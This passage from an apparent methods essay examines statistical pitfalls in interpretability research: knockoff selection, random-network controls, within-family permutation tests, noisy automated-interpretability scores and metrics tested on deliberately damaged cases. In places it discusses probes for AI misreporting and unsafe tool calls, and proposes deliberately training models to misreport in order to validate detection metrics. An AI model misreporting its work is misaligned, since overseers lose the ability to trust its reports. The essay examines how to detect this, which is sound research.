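Useless features are expected to produce negative values of W by chance, and the knockoff+ rule relies on this. When the rule selects 129 features at a 10% target, up to 11 others can have a W of −0.158 or below. Enkhbayar, however, interprets the features with the most negative W, down to −0.445, as actively misleading.

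Some of the 383 unselected features also carry information about sentiment. The study found 332 features with a positive W and 180 with a zero or negative one. If useless features are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, no more than about 180 of the positive ones should be useless, leaving roughly 150 or more informative features. The selected list probably contains about 117 of these, after allowing for 12 false discoveries, so by this estimate the study missed at least 30. Many other features may be related to sentiment but add nothing beyond the rest of the 512.

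Some knockoffs may also have been too similar to their originals to reveal a difference. In Enkhbayar's construction, the correlation between a feature and its knockoff is 1 − s/v, where v is the feature's variance and s is the same for every feature. If s were 0.1, a feature with a variance of 2 would have a correlation of 0.95 with its knockoff, so even if it were informative, it could easily get a small or negative W. The study does not report the value of s.

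### Networks that have learned nothing

A feature can be truly related to a label without reflecting anything the network learned, because much of the information in activations comes directly from the input text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a random-network control to detect this. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and records the same statistic for each, such as a probe's accuracy. Phipson and Smyth's formula then gives the p-value, with random networks in place of shuffled labels.

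A label permutation test checks whether the activations contain information about the label, while a random-network test checks whether training added any. Even a random network usually gives a word the same starting vector each time it appears, so the average activation for a film review depends on whether the review contains "terrible" or "superb". A probe can learn to tell these reviews apart. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between activations and labels, so a probe on a random network can easily pass a label permutation test.

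The paper describes three experiments, each with 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes used BERT's average activations to classify 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did show a growing advantage.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes identified nouns, verbs and so on in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than it was over a simple majority guess.
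- **Places.** Probes estimated the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m. Here the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

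The sentiment result does not show that the probe's success comes from training. BERT may still have information about sentiment, and training may have added some of it. Probes on the random networks already do well because individual words reveal a lot about sentiment, and a small improvement from training could be hard to detect with 1,000 sentences. The source of the information may not matter to someone who just wants a working detector, but it is crucial for a claim that a network has learned to represent honesty.

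The number of random networks also limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 random networks, the minimum is about 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Alternatively, the researcher could compare each layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random network.

Other controls change less of the network. A researcher can randomise a single block of layers, use a checkpoint from early in training, or rotate the activations at random. Rotation mixes the individual units together but preserves all the information available to a linear probe. It can therefore test a claim that particular units are special, but not whether a standard linear probe beats chance.

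The random-network control is harder to apply to SAE features, because each random network needs its own SAE and a feature in the trained network's SAE has no counterpart in the others. Researchers can compare the best feature in each SAE, or the number of features that pass a test, but they cannot get a p-value for each feature in the usual way.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on random versions of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe what activated each feature, then measured how well the descriptions identified where the feature was active. In many settings, random networks scored about as well as trained ones, so a description that scores well is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. Scores fell to around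 chance when the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared.

However, features from random networks usually responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety in later layers. Counting the different tokens that activate a selected feature is an easy way to spot one that merely responds to a particular word.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They kept parts of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a test of how well a few features predict a concept, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A feature can therefore help predict a concept even if its direction in the activations is close to random.

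They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. The features they recovered were largely the most common ones. If real SAEs behave similarly, the feature for a rare behaviour may be missing from the dictionary, in which case no screening method could find it.

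A researcher can also measure directly how much the input text predicts. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probed small models just before they answered 784 factual questions and compared each probe with classifiers that used only information about the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. The probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers, which is within the variation between folds. Its advantage in predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B.

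Kazei points out that even a probe with no real advantage would tend to come out slightly ahead in this comparison, because the probe's result is the best from 29 layers, while the text classifiers' result is the best from only four versions.

### Two positives from one scenario

Thousands of responses can come from very few independent cases. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, looked for ways to change a model's activations so that it would make more or fewer harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They first trained a probe at each layer to predict unsafe calls and chose the layer with the best balanced accuracy. The 2,560 validation responses came from only 16 scenarios, each in five languages, with 32 responses to each prompt.

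Qwen3.5-9B made an unsafe call in only two of its responses. Its best probe had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, the highest of the three models tested, but half of that score depends on those two responses. The other two models had 318 and 1,715 unsafe responses in the validation data. The Qwen probe's ordinary accuracy was 93.8%, lower than the 99.9% from always predicting "safe".

The probe reads the activations before the model begins its answer, so all 32 responses to a prompt share the same activations and get the same prediction. The 2,560 responses therefore give the probe only 80 distinct inputs. The reported scores imply that the probe flagged both unsafe responses and 158 safe ones, which together make up all the responses to five prompts. If both unsafe responses came from one prompt, a useless probe that flagged five of the 80 prompts at random would flag that prompt one time in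 16. Choosing the best of 32 layers makes such a chance result more likely.

Bonás and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families of related scenarios, which keeps translations and repeated responses together. The validation set has 11 families, so they drew 11 with replacement for each resample. In 3,491 of 10,000 resamples, all the responses belonged to one class, so balanced accuracy was undefined.

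This number matches what would happen if both unsafe responses came from the same family. The chance that 11 draws all miss one particular family is

(10/11)¹¹ ≈ 0.350

which predicts about 3,505 one-class resamples. If the two responses had come from different families, the chance of missing both would be (9/11)¹¹, or about 0.11, and only about 1,100 resamples would have failed. Bonás and colleagues confirm that both came from one family. Resampling individual responses would have made the evidence look stronger, since only about 13.5% of resamples would then contain no unsafe response.

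The other 6,509 resamples all include that family, and the probe detects both of its unsafe responses. Recall is therefore 100% in every usable resample, and the confidence interval reflects only the variation in false alarms. Bonás and colleagues warn that even a narrow interval is limited evidence here. Detecting two out of two independent positives would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true recall as low as 22%. If the two count as a single case, the lower limit falls to 5%.

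The same problem could affect a probe trained on a handful of misreports. Tyagi and Heimersheim drew their few positives at random from a much larger pool, so even three examples could come from different emails or questions. But three confirmed misreports from one real investigation may all involve the same task, and a probe could then learn to recognise the task instead of the misreporting.

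## Comparing evaluation metrics over a handful of models or responses

Both unsafe responses in the PRISM validation data came from one family of scenarios. Models also come in families, so a metric can seem to track a property when it only separates one family from another. The 21-model study by Holmström and colleagues contains a clear example.

BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3 each supply five of their models, and the last is SmolLM3. They computed four metrics of how far each model shares its representations across ten languages:

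- ANC (average neuron-wise correlation) is the average correlation between a neuron's activations on sentences in one language and on their translations.
- ILO (interlingual local overlap) reflects how often the nearest neighbours of a token's activation vector come from other languages.
- CKA (centred kernel alignment) shows whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in another.
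- λ is the share of tokens whose activations look more typical of another language than of their own.

Each model's transfer score is its average performance on five tasks in languages other than English, after training on English examples. Each metric was tested by shuffling the transfer scores 10,000 times among all 21 models, and then another 10,000 times only within each model family.

| Metric | Rank correlation with transfer | p, shuffling all models | p, shuffling within families |
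|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.0001 | 0.405 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.018 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.558 | 0.931 |

ILO and ANC both have a p-value of 0.0001 in the first test because that is about the lowest value 10,000 shuffles can give. In the second test, ILO is still significant at the 0.05 level but ANC is not.

### How families produce a correlation

An invented table of nine models shows how this can happen. Families X, Y and Z each have three sizes of model.

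| Model | Transfer score | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X small | 41 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| X medium | 43 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| X large | 45 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Y small | 52 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Y medium | 54 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Y large | 56 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Z small | 63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z medium | 65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Z large | 67 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Metric A has a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, and Metric B has one of 1. If the researcher shuffles all nine scores, A's p-value is about 0.001 and B's is about 0.000003, so both look excellent.

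But metric A gets nearly all of its correlation from putting the three families in the right order. Any metric that does this has a correlation of at least 0.80 here, even if it ranks the models backwards within every family. So metric A could be measuring anything that differs between the families, such as the tokeniser or the year of release.

Shuffling only within families keeps that advantage in every shuffled table. All 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible shuffles give A a correlation between 0.80 and 1. In 120 of them, the correlation is at least as high as the real one, so A's p-value is 120/216, or 0.56. Only the real order gives B a perfect correlation, so B's p-value is 1/216, or 0.005.

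The ordinary shuffle assumes that the models are exchangeable, but models from the same family are not. Holmström and colleagues put the effective number of independent units in their between-family comparison closer to five than to 21. Five units have only 120 possible orders, so a metric would have to rank the families perfectly, or with only two adjacent families swapped, to get a p-value below 0.05.

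### What the stricter test gives up

The within-family test ignores all differences between families, including real ones. If Qwen3 transfers better than OPT because it shares more across languages, detecting this does not improve a metric's result. A family with one member, such as SmolLM3, contributes nothing. Models also tend to differ less within a family than between families, so there is less variation for a metric to explain.

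With four families of five models, the average within-family correlation of a useless metric has a standard deviation of 0.25. The average must reach about 0.41 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so a metric with a true within-family correlation of 0.4 would pass only about half the time. ANC's p-value of 0.405 is therefore not evidence that ANC is useless.

The result also depends on the choice of statistic. These are the correlations within each family:

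| Metric | BLOOM | OPT | Qwen3 | XGLM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| ANC | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.475 |

ANC correlates with transfer in the expected direction in three families and in the opposite direction in the fourth, XGLM. After each shuffle, Holmström and colleagues recomputed the correlation across all 21 models. That statistic gives more weight to a family whose models are spread widely through the overall ranking, so XGLM may have outweighed the other three.

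If the statistic is instead the average in the last column, counting through all 207,360,000 within-family orders gives a p-value of 0.0017 for ILO and 0.031 for ANC. This is still not enough to support ANC, because a researcher should choose the statistic before seeing the results, and 0.031 would not be significant after correcting for four metrics. But the evidence against ANC is weaker than it appears from 0.405 alone.

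ILO's own result is also not significant after correction for testing four metrics. Its p-value of 0.014 is just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would not select ILO either. When Holmström and colleagues averaged ILO over all layers instead of taking its peak, the p-value was 0.009, which passes both corrections.

Model size is another possible explanation, because in most families larger models both share more and transfer better. Shuffling within families does not remove this effect, and in the invented table the number of parameters would also pass that test, with a p-value of 0.005. Holmström and colleagues controlled for size in a separate analysis, where ILO and ANC both kept correlations of about 0.84, but that analysis did not remove the differences between families. They do not report a test that removes both effects at once, and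 with five models per family, little variation would remain to test.

They also compared languages within each model, which gave 189 model-language pairs. ILO correlated positively with transfer in 20 of the 21 models, with a median correlation of 0.68. ANC, measured between each language and English, also correlated positively with transfer in 20 models, with a median of 0.77. Within models, ANC does about as well as ILO.

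The p-values were below 0.001 for every metric tested this way, but the 189 model-language pairs cover only nine languages. Holmström and colleagues shuffled the languages within each model. If they shuffled each model separately, a language that scored low in every model was counted as new evidence each time. Applying the same shuffle to all 21 models would avoid this.

### Averages over many networks

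Researchers who study generalisation, meaning how well a trained network does on new data, met these problems earlier and with far more networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2019) compared over 40 measures that might predict generalisation, using more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained for the study. The training settings were varied systematically so that networks differing in only one setting could be compared. This serves the same purpose as comparing models within a family, but it is possible only when a researcher has the resources to train the models.

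Dziugaite et al. (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a measure should be judged on every setting, including the worst, because an average can hide settings where the measure fails. Neither ILO nor ANC does well by that standard, since ILO shows no relation to transfer in XGLM and ANC's relation is reversed.

### Integrated information and theory of mind

Other studies have many rows but few independent cases. Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, analysed 165,365 samples that came from a few dozen test questions.

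The study uses integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that the whole generates information beyond what its parts generate separately, a quantity called Φ. Li examined whether Φ was higher for people's better answers to tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend. Human raters had scored the answers 0 or 1, or from 0 to 2 in one version of one task. Li stresses that even a positive result would not show that the representations were conscious.

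To compute Φ, Li fed each question and its answers to one of four language models and combined their activations at a chosen layer. This produced one vector per token of the answer, with 4,096 or 8,192 dimensions. Li reduced the vectors to four dimensions and recorded whether each dimension was above or below its mean, so every token put the system in one of 16 states. Li then calculated Φ from the frequencies of transitions between states, using both the 3.0 and 4.0 versions of the theory.

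Single answers were too short for this analysis, and the scores were uneven. Li kept only questions whose answers had received at least two different scores, which left 13 questions in the hints task, 19 in the false-belief task and 12 in the irony task. Li then joined the answers that had received the same score on the same question into one long series. Where there was too little human text, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini generated more, based on the real answers, until there were at least 1,000 words to draw from.

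Like Tyagi and Heimersheim's synthetic emails, the generated answers are not independent cases. Here they lengthen a series instead of adding rows, but they can still distort the comparison. Li used generated answers only when the human ones ran out, so the rarer score probably has a larger share of generated text. A measure that detects language-model style could then separate the two scores even if it carried no information about theory of mind.

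### Three criteria and a negative result

Li set three criteria. First, the better answers had to have the higher average Φ in more than 80% of a task's questions. Second, a Wilcoxon rank test had to show a significant difference between the scores, with a Holm correction (a refinement of Bonferroni) when there were three scores. For the third, Li compared the cross-validated AUCs of logistic regressions trained on Φ and on span representations, a simple summary of the activations at the start and end of the series.

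None of these is a shadow-feature test. Li ran the analysis with either the answers reordered or the activation dimensions shuffled, but did not add shuffled copies of the measures to compare with the originals.

With the dimensions in their original order, no combination of task, model and version of Φ met all three criteria, and at the models' last layers none met even the first. When Li looked at 13 layers per model, four combinations met the first two criteria, three of them in the hints task. In all four, Φ predicted the scores poorly, and Li concluded that the differences between answers more likely reflect ordinary properties of the text.

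Chance would produce about as many successes. If Φ were useless, the probability that the better answers would have the higher Φ in more than 80% of questions would be about 1.1% for 13 questions, 1.9% for 12 and 0.2% for 19. Each task has 104 combinations of layer, model and version, so there should be about three false successes on the first criterion across the three tasks.

The second criterion is too easy to meet because it treats repeated measurements as separate cases. Li built each series ten times with different random seeds, and the Wilcoxon test used all ten, so the 13 hint questions could supply 130 values for each score. If the ten repeats have a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the average is 5.5 times what the test assumes. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% would then give a false positive about 40% of the time, in a simple calculation that ignores the matching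 of scores by question. The first criterion avoids this problem by averaging over the seeds.

Random cross-validation folds would cause leakage in the third criterion, since series built from the same answers could appear in both the training and test data. The leakage would help span representations most, because they preserve more detail about particular words. Their higher AUC is therefore weak evidence that they capture answer quality.

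A few combinations did meet all three criteria after Li shuffled the dimensions, all in the last layer of Mixtral-8x7B on the Strange Stories task. Li treats this as a tentative sign worth following up. But if Li shuffled the dimensions the same way for every token, the four reduced dimensions would stay the same, except that their signs might reverse. Something else would then have to explain the new successes, such as which answers the procedure happened to select.

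The negative result is credible in one respect, because Φ failed even though counting repeats as independent makes false positives more likely. But the study could easily have missed a modest effect. If Φ were higher for the better answer in 70% of questions, it would meet the first criterion in the hints task only about 20% of the time.

### Metrics that change from run to run

Averaging over repeats helps most when a metric is noisy, and some metrics are so noisy that a single run is almost worthless. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise in automated interpretability scores, which rate a language model's descriptions of SAE features. Heap and colleagues also used these scores.

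They scored samples of up to about 270 features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B in four ways, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. For each change they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features comes from scoring the same feature repeatedly. An ICC of 1 means every run gives a feature the same score, and 0 means the differences between features are no larger than noise would produce. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The table shows two of the changes, with Pythia's value first and Apertus's second.

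| Score | What it measures | ICC, new random examples | ICC, reworded description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Correlation between predicted and real activations | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | AUC for telling texts that activate the feature from others | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | AUC for judging whether the marked words are the right ones | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
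| Purity | Whether only the described concept activates the feature strongly | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description makes little difference to most of the scores, but drawing new example texts from the same collection changes them almost completely. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would. A researcher who tested only rewording would think simulation was very reliable.

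Unreliability limits how well a metric can track anything else. If the noise is unrelated to the property, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √ICC

With an ICC of 0.18, a metric whose noise-free scores correlated perfectly with the property would have an observed correlation of only about 0.42. If scores were normally distributed with this reliability in each class, a true AUC of 0.8 would fall to about 0.64, far below the 0.84 expected from the best of 200 useless candidates in the misreporting example.

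Averaging K runs raises the reliability to K × ICC / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC). Detection would need about 14 runs on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75, the level van der Ben and colleagues call good. For simulation and purity, the estimates don't suggest that averaging would help.

A precise metric can still have a low ICC if the features in the sample are all about equally interpretable, because there is little real variation to detect. Scores can also change between text collections because of true differences, since a feature that responds to computer code will look different on Wikipedia. But a change of collection does not explain why scores vary so much between new draws from the same collection.

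The average score over hundreds of features can also be stable when the individual scores are not. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. A score that cannot rank features might therefore still rank models. But this seems less likely because, for every score and both models, the choices in the scoring procedure together accounted for more of the variation than the design of the SAE did.

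Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new random draws before interpreting any differences. They suggest caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between the lists of top features is less than twice what chance would produce, though these checks assess only consistency.

### Testing metrics on known damage

Testing whether a metric measures the right thing requires cases where the answer is known. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, created such cases by deliberately damaging explanations of how each input feature affects a model's predictions. Such an explanation might be a curve relating a patient's age to predicted risk. The metric they propose adds up these effects to rebuild the model's predictions, then measures how well the rebuilt predictions match the model's on new data. A score of 1 is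 a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

The strictest control shuffles the values along each curve, so the effects keep their sizes but are matched to the wrong feature values. SHAP explanations scored 0.80 when intact and −0.42 after shuffling. Scores for partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each feature value, fell from 0.70 to −0.65. The metric therefore responds to how the curves match effects to feature values.

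Selbæk and Hammer then gave six metrics the same kind of test, and some established ones failed. Infidelity, which measures how well an explanation predicts changes in the model's output when its inputs change, failed to detect shuffled explanations. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how concentrated the effects are in a few features, gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones, so ranking by either metric could favor a wrong explanation.

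Selbæk and Hammer also avoid counting repeats as separate cases in their main comparison. They trained four kinds of model on each of 13 real datasets with 20 random splits, for 1,040 combinations. They then averaged the results to one value per dataset before testing, leaving 13 cases, because the splits share most of their training data. SHAP still beat partial dependence by 0.096, with a corrected p-value of 0.019.

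They did not apply this rule everywhere. In an exploratory comparison, their metric had a rank correlation of 0.12 with infidelity, with a reported p-value of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁵. That p-value matches a test that treats all 4,160 combinations of dataset, model, split and explanation method as independent. With 13 independent cases, a correlation of 0.12 would have a p-value of about 0.7.

### Models built to have or lack a property

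The same approach can test metrics of models. To test a metric of misreporting, a researcher could train two versions of each of several base models, one to misreport and one to report honestly. A valid metric should be higher for the version trained to misreport. Comparing versions of the same base model removes differences in architecture, size and original training data, which a within-family shuffle removes only partly.

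If a metric is useless, it has a 50% chance of ordering each pair correctly, so ordering all m pairs correctly gives a p-value of 1/2ᵐ. With five pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.031. Screening 200 metrics with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 12 pairs, all ordered correctly. The pairs must come from separate base models, because 12 pairs made from one model would show only that the metric works on that model.

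Some of the models Holmström and colleagues tested come close to this. OPT's training text is predominantly English, so its models should share little across languages, and all four metrics gave low values for them. But including OPT also inflates the metrics' correlations with transfer. Without OPT, ILO's correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.78 and ANC's from 0.84 to 0.64. A model family that differs from the others in many ways at once is a weak control, because almost any metric that separates it from them will look valid.

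Comparing the same model before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) is closer to a matched pair. In BLOOM's smallest model, λ rose from 0.21 to 0.84 after tuning, and ILO from 0.25 to 0.37. The metrics can therefore change without a change of architecture, but these results don't show that sharing increased as much as λ did. A better test would be to train models with matched architectures on different mixtures of languages, as Holmström and colleagues propose.

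Some faults in a metric can be found without comparing models. The method for λ keeps only the directions that carry 98% of the variance in the activations. In every model with a high λ, that left just two dimensions at the layer where λ peaked. Probes could not identify a text's language from the kept directions, but they identified it with 96% to 99% accuracy from the discarded ones. This probe result is stronger evidence against λ than its correlation of 0.52 with transfer, which comes from only 21 related models.

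Matched pairs have their own confounders. If every misreporting model is trained on the same invented conversations, a metric may detect the effects of that training instead of misreporting. The honest versions should get the same amount of training on similar material. The researcher should also use several training methods and check that the metric works on each. A random network, the control used for probes, is a less demanding comparison because it lacks everything that training provides, not just the property of interest.

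Results from constructed cases may also not hold for natural ones. On five artificial datasets with independent features, Selbæk and Hammer found that SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence every time, as their theory predicts. On the 13 real datasets, where features are related, SHAP did better in 12. A metric that detects trained misreporting might do poorly on misreporting that arises on its own, so it needs testing on any available natural cases.
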